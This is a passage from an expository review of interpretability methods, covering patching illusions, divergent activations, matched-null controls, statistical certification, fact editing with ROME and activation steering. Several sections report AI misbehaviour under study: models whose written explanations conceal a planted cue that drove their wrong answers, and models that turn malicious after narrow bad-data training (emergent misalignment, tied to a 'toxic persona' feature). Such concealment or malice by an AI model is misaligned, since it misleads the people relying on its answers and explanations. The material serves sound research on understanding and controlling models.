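A component can also have no effect under patching but a large one under ablation, for example if its activity is 5 on both inputs. It may supply a constant that the network needs without helping the network tell the inputs apart.

Khemais proves that removing a direction from a single component has the same effect throughout the network whether the researcher edits the weights or the activations. The important difference between removal and patching is the replacement value, although Khemais presents the theorem as a contrast between patching activations and editing weights. If r is the new activity, the score changes by βᵢ[r − αᵢ(B)], where r is zero for removal, an average for mean ablation and αᵢ(A) for patching. Resample ablation with A as the source would therefore match patching exactly.

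The formulas assume that changing one component does not change the others, an assumption that self-repair violates. Khemais tested the theory on small transformers trained on an artificial task. Across 39 ablations, its predictions were generally worse where components interacted more (rank correlation −0.83). For real language models, the theorem is best treated as a warning that the two methods can disagree for a simple reason, so disagreement alone is not evidence of self-repair.

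### The patching illusion

So far, the researcher has known which component she was changing. When she patches a single direction, she can change the answer through a part of the network that plays no role in ordinary runs. *Subspace patching* copies only the part of an activation that lies along a direction v of length 1:

h_new = h_base + (vᵀh_source − vᵀh_base)v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can mislead. In its small example, a layer has three activations, (x, y, z), and the output is 2y + z. The value of x differs between inputs but doesn't affect the output. Changing y would affect the output, but y is always 0, so the output equals z.

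Let the base activations be (−1, 0, −1), giving an output of −1, and the source activations be (1, 0, 1), giving an output of 1. The researcher patches along (1, 1, 0), which she first divides by √2 to give it a length of 1. The projections are 1/√2 for the source and −1/√2 for the base, so she adds √2 times the direction, or (1, 1, 0), to the base. The result is

(−1, 0, −1) + (1, 1, 0) = (0, 1, −1),

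and the output is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1. The network now gives the source's answer, although z has not changed. Patching x alone would have done nothing because the output ignores it, and patching y alone would have done nothing because y is 0 on both inputs. The combined direction takes the difference in x and turns it into a change in y.

Large networks have room for many such combinations. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 internal activations but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 independent directions do not affect the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues searched for directions whose patching changes the answer in the indirect-object task. One direction they found, in an MLP, seemed to represent the position of the names, although that MLP had a negligible role in Wang and colleagues' analysis. Searching for directions that change the network's output does not exclude directions like this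 one.

### The reply to the illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the algebra but reject the word "illusion". They think that such patches reveal real structure in the network. The output in the example can also be written as

2y + z = (x + y) − (x − y) + z.

On ordinary inputs, y is 0 and x equals z, so all three terms carry the answer and the first two cancel. Patching along (1, 1, 0) changes x + y from −1 to 1 and leaves x − y at −1, which breaks the cancellation. On this reading, the patch changes a real copy of the answer that another copy normally cancels. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this reading but find it implausible in practice, because their results suggest that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would contain such a canceling pair.

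Wu and colleagues also criticise the test for detecting illusions. The test splits a direction into a part that has no effect on the output of the following weights and a part that does, then patches with the second part alone. If the effect is much smaller than with the whole direction, the direction counts as illusory. For the direction that carries the answer, (0, 0, 1), the second part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with it moves the output from −1 to −0.6, a fifth of the full effect, so the test wrongly classifies the direction as illusory.

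This criticism depends on the vector's length. If the researcher rescales (0, 0.4, 0.2) to a length of 1, as the patching formula requires, the output moves all the way to 1. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but in this example it removes the discrepancy. The test still cannot separate good directions from bad ones here. The network has only one output, so the responsive parts of (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) point the same way, and both directions pass after rescaling.

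Wu and colleagues also object that patching the directions in GPT-2's MLPs made the model give the predicted answer at most 4.2% of the time, although it gets 91.6% of the sentences right without patching. In their own work on another model, they had found directions that succeeded about 85% of the time. Makelov and colleagues relied instead on how far the patch moved the logit difference, which can shift a lot without changing the answer. The low success rate is a good reason to doubt that strong illusions are common in practice, but it does not affect the argument that they are possible.

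Specifying the claim resolves much of the dispute. Patching along (1, 1, 0) changes the output, so the effect claim is true on either reading. The mechanism claim is about why the unmodified network gives different answers to the two inputs, and z accounts for that whole difference. The researcher can check this by copying both x and y from the source, which gives (1, 0, −1) and leaves the output at −1. If patching a direction has a large effect but patching the whole component containing it has none, there is reason to suspect that the patch has created a signal that does not normally reach the output.

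Even this check can mislead, because parts that a network uses can also cancel each other out. The name movers and negative name movers push the output in opposite directions, so researchers who patched them together might underestimate both. Researchers therefore also need to trace where a direction gets its signal and which later components respond to it. Makelov and colleagues did this for a direction in the residual stream that carries the position of the names, and found that its role in the circuit matched what its effect on the output had suggested.

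## Controls, statistical tests and reporting rules

Suppose a researcher edits a direction in a chatbot, and it then refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests instead of 90. The edit caused the drop, but she still has to explain why. Any edit of the same size in the same place might have had the same effect. The edit might have put the network into a state that no prompt produces, or she might have tried 200 directions and reported the best one. To show dependence under controls, she needs comparisons, chosen before she sees the results, that would expose each of these errors.

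### Activations the network never produces

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call an edited activation *divergent* if it falls outside the range the network produces on real inputs of the intended kind. Copying values from one input's activation into another's can cause this. Suppose a layer's activation is a pair of numbers that always lies within a circle of radius 1. If one input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1), copying the first number from the first pair into the second gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that enough copying of this kind produces divergent activations unless the region of natural activations is a box aligned with the axes.

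They also found that three common methods moved activations away from their natural distribution: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and patching directions that a search procedure had matched to variables in an algorithm.

Divergence is harmless if the rest of the computation ignores it. If the next step multiplies the activations h by a weight matrix W, and the edit adds a change v for which Wv = 0, then

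W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh.

Similarly, if later layers respond only to whether a number is positive, raising it from 2 to 9 has no effect on them. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a change is harmless depends on the claim being tested. If later layers cancel a change, it doesn't matter for a claim about the final output, but it may matter for a claim about the layers in between.

The researchers built a small network to show how divergence can mislead. The network adds up the activations of three hidden units and assigns an input to class A if the total is positive. Real A inputs activate the first or second unit, and no real input activates the third. They added the average difference between A and B activations to two B inputs, and both flipped to A. One flip came entirely from the third unit. Someone who looked only at the network's outputs would count both flips as evidence about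 how it normally recognises A.

Grant and colleagues then moved the edited activations to the nearest point between the real A activations. The flip disappeared, which they take to confirm that divergence had caused it. Their numbers don't support this. The correction turns both edited inputs into the average of the two real A activations, and the network gives that average a score of zero, which is not enough for A. So the flip also disappears in the second case, where the third unit was never active. A point between real activations can be a state that the network never produces. Their other suggestion, checking which units an edit switches on, would correctly single out the first case.

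An edit can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. In a version of the example with a third class, C, and a context signal, the flipped input stays in class A while the signal is below 0.75 and moves to C above that. The unedited inputs move to C only when the signal is above 1.25. A researcher who tested the edit only with signals below 0.75 would conclude that it was safe.

As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the search for directions. The penalty keeps the patched activation close to the average of real activations with the intended values. For a patch meant to turn a short hostile review into a short favourable one, the target is the average activation over real short favourable reviews. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering the accuracy of the patches. In an artificial task with ten classes, training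 on a version of the penalty alone cut divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99%, and the directions worked better on classes outside the training set.

The penalty reduces all divergence, harmful or not, and Grant and colleagues warn that even a small divergence can activate a hidden pathway. The target is an average, so it may itself be an unnatural state, as in their example.

### A cause that the experimenter planted

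An edit can stay within the natural range and still work for the wrong reason. Knowing at least one true cause in advance helps test controls for this problem, so Arshia Eftekharizadeh planted one for *What Would Falsify It?* (September 2026).

The models answered 2,116 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a cue: "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)." X was always wrong. The cue raised the rate of choosing X by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models, from a baseline of about 22%. When the models had to explain why they had chosen X, they mentioned the expert only 0.4% of the time for Llama-3.2-3B, 1.8% for Qwen3-1.7B and 6.4% for Qwen3-8B.

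The cue clearly affected the answers, but that leaves open whether it also affected the computation behind the explanations. A model might use the expert's opinion without mentioning it, or it might generate a reason from the answer alone, and the explanation could look the same either way. Eftekharizadeh kept the answer fixed at X and compared prompts in which the expert had named X with prompts in which the expert had named another wrong option. The main outcome was how far an edit moved the model's prediction of the explanation's first token, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the expert's opinion in the prompt.

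Eftekharizadeh paired each of three kinds of result with a *matched null*, a comparison that is as similar as possible but lacks the information in question. Researchers often treat these results as signs that a network uses a variable, but each can have another explanation.

| Sign of use | Innocent explanation | Matched null |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution: a few components carry most of the effect | They matter for writing any text | Random components of the same type from the same layers |
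| Transport: activations copied from the answering run change the explaining run | Any foreign activation would change it | Activations from a run with a different cue |
| Recoverability: a direction predicts the cue | The network doesn't use the information | A direction fitted to scrambled cue labels |

The attribution method could detect a large effect. In an earlier test with a different cue, 24 of 476 components recovered 91% of the cue's effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as random components did. For the explanation, the ratio to random components in the deciding check was 1.85, below the required 2. The ratio of the effect to its variation was 0.57, also below the required 2.

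In the transport test, nearly all of the movement in the prediction came from inserting activations from another run. Activations from a run with the same cue moved the prediction by 0.194, which at first looked like a success, but activations from a run with a different cue moved it by 0.189. After a correction for prompt length, the part that depended on the cue was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022. Activations from a prompt that named a nonexistent option had an effect ten times as large as the real one.

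### The direction and its scrambled twin

The third test was the main one. For each question, Eftekharizadeh subtracted the activations under one cue from those under the other. This removes whatever the question itself contributes and leaves

d = β(new option) − β(old option) + noise,

where β is the pattern of activations that goes with an option. With enough of these differences, one can estimate β for every option and so get a direction for any pair. The estimates predicted differences for questions outside the fitting set with an R² of 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect.

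Eftekharizadeh then edited the activations along these directions, either erasing the component along the direction or replacing it with its value under the other cue. A result would pass only if the real direction's effect was distinguishable from zero, the null's effect was close to zero, and the null reproduced less than half of the real effect, with a margin for uncertainty. Eftekharizadeh used 500 questions to develop the tests and reserved the other 1,616 for one final analysis.

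Erasing the direction in Llama-3.2-3B, where R² was 0.95, moved the prediction by 0.0028 (interval 0.0022 to 0.0035), the largest cue effect of any direction in the study. The result failed because the direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect with edits of about the same size. A random direction drawn to match the spread of the layer's activations had a clearly smaller effect, so the result would have looked convincing with that control alone.

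This control may be too strict. The scrambled direction is still a weighted sum of real differences between cues, so it may keep some of the information that scrambling was meant to remove. Eftekharizadeh acknowledges a different mismatch, which is that scrambling changes which pairs of options occur together, and calls the comparison a stress test. A simpler reason for doubt is that the effect is 0.28% as large as the effect of changing the expert's opinion, so this edit reveals at most a very small part of any influence the cue has on the explanation.

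The other two models failed in different ways. In Qwen3-1.7B, the direction had no detectable effect. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the value had a detectable effect, but it was only about 0.01% as large as the effect of changing the cue.

### One pass and its confounds

In a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, replacing the value along the direction moved the prediction by 0.00047 (interval 0.00020 to 0.00075), and this result met every requirement. The cue influenced this model's answers less than half as much as the 3B model's, but was almost as easy to decode (R² 0.94).

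However, the edits differed in size. Researchers often scale directions to a length of 1 to make them comparable, but erasing them can still change an activation by different amounts. If an activation has a strength of 10 along one direction and 3 along another, erasing the first removes more than three times as much. In the 1B model, the real edit was roughly three times the size of the scrambled one and twelve times the size of the random one. A bigger edit could produce a bigger effect regardless of what information it removed.

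A second confound is that when the expert's choice changes from X to another option and the answer stays at X, the expert also stops agreeing with the answer. The edit may therefore carry information about whether the expert agrees with the answer rather than which option the expert chose. Eftekharizadeh reported the pass with both problems and did not adjust the criterion afterwards. This is the right way to report it, but the pass is weak evidence that the explanation uses the cue.

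Results from the 1B model also show why the final analysis needed new questions. Erasing the direction had an estimated effect of 0.0018 on the questions used for the last preliminary check, with an interval that excluded zero. On the final questions, the estimate was −0.0006 and the interval included zero.

### Why a failed control does not show absence

A claim that fails its control is not established, but it may still be true. Eftekharizadeh's main test, for example, edited one direction at one position, in the layer where the cue was easiest to decode. In the smaller Qwen model and the 3B Llama, that layer was near the start of the network. The explanation might depend on the cue in a later layer, in a different form or across several positions at once, and the test would not detect any of these.

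A negative result can still put a bound on how large the edit's effect could be. In Qwen3-1.7B, the interval for erasing the direction runs from −0.0029 to 0.0030, so the data rule out an average effect larger than about 0.3% of the cue's own effect at the usual confidence level. If the interval had run from −0.4 to 0.4, the researcher would have learned almost nothing from the same estimate of zero.

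The written explanations are less informative. In one run on Qwen3-1.7B, 1,126 of 1,164 explanations were identical before and after an edit. When a model always writes the most likely token, its text changes only if an edit changes which token is most likely, so many small effects would not show up there.

### Statistical tests of circuits

Matched nulls don't exclude chance, because the prompts may happen to suit the hypothesis. In 2024, Claudia Shi and colleagues proposed formal hypothesis tests for claims about circuits. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, cite this work when they explain why a good patching score is not enough. They also want researchers to check that the circuit is minimal, which they write as

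F(M, C∖{k}) > F(M, C) for every component k in the circuit C.

This test makes sense only if F measures the gap between the circuit's behaviour and that of the model M. Removing any single component must widen that gap. The test is stricter than the minimality test Wang and colleagues applied to their circuit for choosing between names. They could remove other heads before testing one, so a head whose backup fully replaces it would pass their test but fail this one. Because researchers estimate the gap from a sample, they also need to show that the increase is larger than chance would produce.

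Amir Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, from July 2026, deals with the uncertainty in such estimates. The researcher first states which inputs X and which interventions I the claim covers, and chooses a score Y between 0 and 1. The quantity to estimate is the population average,

θ = E[Y(X, I)].

With n random tests, a standard formula gives a margin of error of √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), where δ is the acceptable probability of error. For 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.043. The formula assumes the researcher fixed the number of tests in advance. If she checks the score after every hundred tests and stops when it looks good, the probability of error can exceed δ.

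Asiaee uses intervals that hold at every sample size at once, so testing can stop at any time. The simplest version widens the margin after 1,000 tests to about 0.095. Another version accounts for how much the scores vary and can be far narrower. On circuits for the name task in GPT-2 small, its margin after 2,000 tests was about 0.005, compared with 0.070 for the simplest version.

Researchers can also concentrate on the tests most likely to fail, as long as they weight the results. Suppose long reviews make up 10% of the stated population but 40% of the tests. Each long review then counts as a quarter of a test, and each other review as one and a half. A researcher who examines 100 components and reports the best one has to use wider intervals to account for choosing it from so many.

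The guarantee covers only the stated population. Asiaee compared an image classifier with a version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer, swapping some of the units' activations for values from another image and checking whether the two versions still agreed. They agreed 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%, so a certificate for mild swaps doesn't cover severe ones.

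The certificate does not identify the mechanism either, and Asiaee says explicitly that the method addresses estimation, not identification. In the GPT-2 experiment, restoring 13 heads recovered 97.2% of the behaviour on average, and restoring 3 heads recovered 96.4%. Both circuits received a certificate for at least 95%, so the certificate does not show which heads make up the mechanism. The score also counts anything above 100% as 100%, so a circuit that recovers 60% on one prompt and 140% on another averages 80%. That average leaves out the excess recovery that Miller and colleagues found worrying.

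### Validation is not identification

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that interpretability papers regularly confuse validation with identification. Validation shows how well a proposed explanation does on some test, while identification requires reasons why that result supports this explanation over its rivals. Suppose patching a head restores 90% of a chatbot's refusals. To conclude that the head is part of the normal mechanism, a researcher must assume, among other things, that the patch did not activate a dormant pathway, and restoring 95% would not test that assumption any better.

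Lin and Liu first examined ten papers, which one person coded. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions. Five used a validation score to support a causal claim without separating the two, and three did so in part. The papers were selected deliberately, so the counts are not estimates for the whole field.

Two people then independently coded 30 papers, reading only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. They again recorded no dedicated section, which Lin and Liu call their robust finding. But such a section would hardly ever be visible in those materials, so the result of 0 out of 30 is almost no evidence about the main texts.

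The coders also agreed only modestly. They gave the same answer 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.43 on whether a paper substituted validation for identification, and the number of papers that did so was 19 or 26, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements.

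Some of Lin and Liu's coding seems harsh. They record no falsifiability test for Wang and colleagues' paper on the name circuit, although that paper reported that the circuit failed the hardest version of its completeness test. Wang and colleagues did not put this under a heading about identification, but they tested one of the assumptions that Lin and Liu say they should have stated.

Lin and Liu propose a reasonable reporting rule, even if their audit is weak. Under their rule, researchers should say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and, if so, which identification strategy supports it. In the main text, they should list the assumptions, give the evidence for each and either a test or a finding that would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. For the patched head, researchers could check whether later heads respond to the patch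 as they do on real harmful requests. If the later heads don't, researchers should withdraw the claim about the normal mechanism and keep the claim that patching the head changes refusals.

Lin and Liu borrow this practice from economics. Their audit can't show whether it would reduce errors in interpretability, because none of the papers they audited had the section they recommend.

### Rules for drawing conclusions and rules for checking them

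A researcher could state every assumption honestly and still know only that a head matters. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, focus on what she has to find out next. They start from the principle that every result depends on how researchers measured it, and then set out five questions:

1. Is a neuron, a direction, a circuit or something else the right thing to study?
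2. Does the network use the information it represents?
3. What does the component do, beyond making a difference?
4. How do the components depend on one another?
5. What stays the same when the conditions or the network change?

Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing, but after permanent damage to the same region, the singing recovers. The sudden silencing also disturbs other regions, so its immediate effect is poor evidence of what the silenced region does. Ablating a component of an artificial network resembles the sudden silencing, because the network's weights don't adapt afterwards.

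Combining interventions can also reveal how components are organised. Both halves of a mouse's brain contain activity that predicts its next movement. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant region in one half, the activity there recovered quickly, but when they silenced both, it had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Hu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the two regions are partly redundant and that each can restore the other. Neither result alone would have been enough to support this interpretation, just as ablating only one of two attention heads can't show that they are redundant.

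Answering the last question can lead researchers to revisit the first. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed similar across training or model size while the heads that carried it out changed. In such a case, a claim about particular heads may be true of one network, but only the claim about the algorithm carries over. The principles set no thresholds, so two researchers could follow them all and still disagree about whether an effect is large enough to count.

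Lan and colleagues recommend more concrete checks: testing random or complete sets of examples, reporting failures, comparing results with null baselines such as random models, and repeating patching with several kinds of prompt. They want the community to keep revising these guidelines on a shared platform, where researchers would also post replications, negative results and criticisms that don't fit in a paper. They were partly motivated by two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right but their methods made them hard to compare.

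Researchers can revise the guidelines and still fix the criteria in advance, as Eftekharizadeh insists, if they set the criteria before each study and change them only between studies. The 1B result suggests one such revision, which is to match future nulls to the size of the edit from the start.

Lan and colleagues don't treat following their guidelines as proof that a study is correct, and their platform has no users yet. Its most distinctive part would be a record of the experiments and assumptions behind each claim. If several papers relied on a refusal direction and someone found that its null reproduced most of the effect, readers of those papers would get a warning. Such a record would be useful for claims that researchers already treat as established, because an error in one can affect every conclusion that depends on it. Lan and colleagues also suggest using software to weigh the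 evidence and estimate how likely each claim is to be true. Those estimates would depend on someone's judgement of how much an experiment supports a claim, which researchers currently disagree about.

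## Evidence from steering and editing

Tracing a direction's signal through a network takes a lot of work, so many researchers test a component more directly, by using it to control the model. If the behaviour changes as they would expect from the component's supposed role, they count this as evidence that it has that role.

*Steering* adds a direction v to the activations while the model runs:

h_new = h + αv

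*Activation steering* adds a vector v to a network's activations as it runs, multiplied by a number α that sets the strength. A simple way to get v is to average the activations over examples that show a behaviour and subtract the average over examples that don't. *Weight editing* changes the weights themselves, so the effect lasts without further intervention. Both methods can insert a signal that the researcher computed and that the unedited network may never produce.

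### Where a model keeps its facts

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They used *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching. On 1,000 factual prompts, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored activations from the run without noise. Restoring one layer's activation at the last token of the name recovered up to 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

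Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name, and that later attention heads copy the result to the end of the prompt. To test this, they developed a weight-editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats a weight matrix W in an MLP as a lookup table, in which an input k identifies the subject and the output Wk carries facts about it. The researcher searches for an output v* that makes the model give a new answer, then changes W so that the subject's input k* produces v*. Without a correction that protects other facts, the change is

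W_new = W + (v* − Wk*)k*ᵀ / (k*ᵀk*).

Multiplying W_new by k* gives exactly v*, and any input at right angles to k* gives the same output as before.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested ROME on 7,500 false statements. The table shows how often the model preferred the false answer to the true one, how often it did so with a rephrased prompt, and how often it still preferred the true answer for similar subjects.

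| Method | New answer (%) | Rephrased prompt (%) | Similar subjects unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Edits generalised best when made at the last token of the subject's name and in the middle layers. Generalisation peaked at layer 18, close to where the largest effects had appeared in tracing. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

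### Tracing does not predict where editing works

That comparison used averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) made it fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, an edit should work better in layers with a large tracing effect for that fact. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. Across layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

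These percentages make the contrast look larger than it is. On average, ROME achieved more than 96% of the maximum possible improvement at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the poor results at the last layer. But tracing also failed to predict success on rephrased prompts and with other editing methods.

Hase and colleagues then tried editing problems that resemble tracing more closely, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The closest match was training the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name. Even there, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variance.

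Their suggested explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Information accumulates in the residual stream, so an edit in one layer may override what other layers contribute. ROME searches for v* starting from the desired answer, and its update guarantees that the edited layer will produce v*. An edit can therefore succeed in any layer where the input identifies the subject and some output would change the answer, whether or not that layer held the original fact. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact. If so, a successful edit in one of them can't show that the fact was there before.

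Hase and colleagues think tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact, which need not be the best place to change the answer.

It is also unclear how much of the model's knowledge an edit changes. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that ROME does much worse on tests of symmetry, where the statement is reversed, and synonymy, where a synonym replaces a word. The paper concludes that the edits look more like brittle patterns of words than changes in factual knowledge. The failures on reversed statements don't count against the traced location, because Meng and colleagues found that the model stores a fact and its reverse separately. The failures on synonyms are harder to discount, because anyone who believed that a lawyer treats toothache would also believe that a lawyer treats tooth pain.

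### Successful edits at random places

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem outside factual recall. They started from earlier work that used probes to choose 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads and steered those heads to make the model's answers more truthful. With the original steering method, steering the chosen heads worked far better than steering random sets of 16, which would normally count as a successful control.

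Wang and Veitch then searched for the best edit at each location by training small changes to the heads' outputs on pairs of true and false answers. At the chosen heads, the best edit worked about as well as fine-tuning that wasn't restricted to particular heads, but the best edits at random heads were often just as good. Of 24 randomly picked heads edited one at a time, five were each enough on their own, and none of the five had scored well with a probe.

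The original control had compared good edits at the chosen heads with poor edits elsewhere. The same activations had determined both the heads and the directions to add, so the method was likely to work best at those heads. A trained edit has the opposite weakness. It learns from examples of truthful answers and may introduce what it learned at whatever location the researcher selects, so its success gives little evidence about what was there before. However, the chosen heads kept a small advantage in raising the probability of true answers in a multiple-choice test, so they may have some special connection with truth that doesn't show up in the model's free-form answers.

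*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) still distinguishes what an edit does from how the unedited model works. For factual recall, causal tracing still supports the claim that middle-layer MLPs at the end of a name carry information the answer depends on. ROME's success in editing facts adds little support to the claim that the facts are stored there.

### Persona features and emergent misalignment

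Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for its cause in OpenAI's GPT-4o. One version trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

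The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and ranked them by how much their activity rose after training on bad data. They steered the original model with 1,000 of the highest-ranked features and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making more than 10% of answers incoherent. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotations from morally dubious characters and to jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions' answers much less malicious.

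They also compared models trained on bad data with models trained on correct answers in the same fields. The rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. Steering towards the feature made the incorrect advice more likely and almost all of the correct advice less likely. This suggests that training might strengthen the feature because playing a toxic character helps a model predict bad advice, though it also leads to other bad behaviour.

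Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar effects in four open-weight models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models almost to their baseline.

These results establish that certain directions can produce and suppress misalignment, but it is less certain that training caused the misalignment through them. Wang and colleagues chose the ten features for their power to produce misalignment, so that power partly reflects the selection. It would be useful to compare them with the best of 1,000 random directions at matched strengths. Suppression is more informative because the features were not selected for it, but subtracting a toxic persona might also counteract misalignment that came from somewhere else.

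The strength of an edit affects what a researcher can conclude from it. Suppose training raises a feature's average activity from 1 to 3, and the model becomes misaligned. If returning the feature to 1 removes the misalignment, the rise was probably needed for it. If the researcher has to push the feature to −20, she has shown only that a strong push in the opposite direction removes the misalignment. Wang and colleagues used the strongest push that kept answers coherent, not one matched to the change that training had produced. Resetting the feature to its original value in the misaligned model would be a better test of the cause, and holding it at that value throughout training to see whether misalignment still emerges would be better still.

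Other observations suggest that the feature is only part of the explanation. When 5% of the training data was bad, the toxic persona feature's activation rose while measured misalignment stayed at zero. A model that had learned to write insecure code became almost fully aligned again after further training on correct health advice, but the feature's activation had not returned to its original level. A modest rise is therefore not enough to cause misalignment in these models. There may be a threshold, or other changes may be necessary too. Vetter and colleagues found that training on bad data also suppresses features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant.

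Wang and colleagues call the persona account a "plausible explanation" and say that how training activates the toxic persona feature is unclear. The account has more support than steering alone could provide, mainly because of the comparison with models trained on correct data. But the experiments have not established how much of the misalignment depends on the feature.

### How reliably steering works

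As with circuit scores, a good average for steering can hide failures on individual prompts. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as short-sightedness and willingness to accept correction. They measured how quickly the model's preference for the target answer rose with steering strength. A negative slope means that steering reduces that preference. If 60 questions have a slope of 2 and 40 have a slope of −1, the average is 0.8 even though steering fails on 40 of the 100 questions.

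For several behaviours, the slope was negative for almost half the questions. Some of the variation depended on whether the target answer was labelled A or B, or Yes or No, even though the researchers had balanced these labels when they computed the directions. A direction that supposedly represents short-sightedness may therefore partly represent a preference for answering A or B. Behaviours that were easy to steer in one of the two models tested tended to be easy to steer in the other.

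Adding instructions to the prompts weakened steering on average, but it usually still worked. Steering carried over best when the model already behaved similarly with the old and new prompts. This is inconvenient for developers, who mostly want steering to produce behaviour that a model doesn't already show. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) still treats the unreliable effects as an established problem to explain.

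*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods with prompting, in which the model is simply asked for the desired output. For each of 500 concepts at each of four sites in two Gemma models, a language model rated answers from 0 to 2 on whether they included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them made the overall score zero. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes this ranking, arguing from tests on the larger Gemma model that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

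The *AxBench* ranking is useful for choosing a steering method, but it is a poor guide to which method best explains the model. Prompting succeeds in the benchmark without requiring any knowledge of the network's internals, which shows that good control is possible without understanding the mechanism.

### Hacking's argument from manipulation

The philosopher Ian Hacking made a stronger claim, that being able to use something to change other things shows that it is real. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), he described physicists who changed the charge on a niobium ball by spraying it with electrons or positrons, and concluded, "if you can spray them then they are real." He thought that people may doubt a theory about electrons but can hardly doubt that electrons exist when they routinely use them this way.

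Researchers use the toxic persona feature to make a model malicious, but Hacking's argument does not settle the dispute about it. His argument is about whether a thing exists, and nobody doubts that the direction exists, because any list of numbers of the right length defines one. The dispute is about whether the direction represents a persona and whether the model relies on it when nobody is steering. A thing can exist without having the role that an experimenter proposes for it, as in Makelov and colleagues' patching example, where patching along a direction changed the answer even though that direction was not part of the normal mechanism.

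Hacking's full argument also requires experimenters to understand a thing's causal properties well enough to build instruments that use it to investigate something else, which takes more than one successful manipulation. The persona work partly meets this requirement. Wang and colleagues predicted whether a dataset contained correct or incorrect advice by testing whether steering with the toxic persona feature made the dataset's answers more probable. The predictions scored 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is a modest success, because the researchers had selected the feature partly by using models trained on some of the same datasets. Predictions about new datasets would be better evidence that they understand what the feature does.

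### Control without an explanation

Many developers may not need to know whether an intervention that changes a model's behavior works through the mechanism the model normally uses. Joshi and colleagues describe a recent movement towards *pragmatic interpretability*, whose supporters judge methods by measurable results on test tasks instead of by whether they explain the model. On this view, developers should subtract a direction if doing so stops a chatbot from giving malicious answers and does little other damage. According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a feature can likewise be useful for control even when its mechanistic interpretation is wrong.

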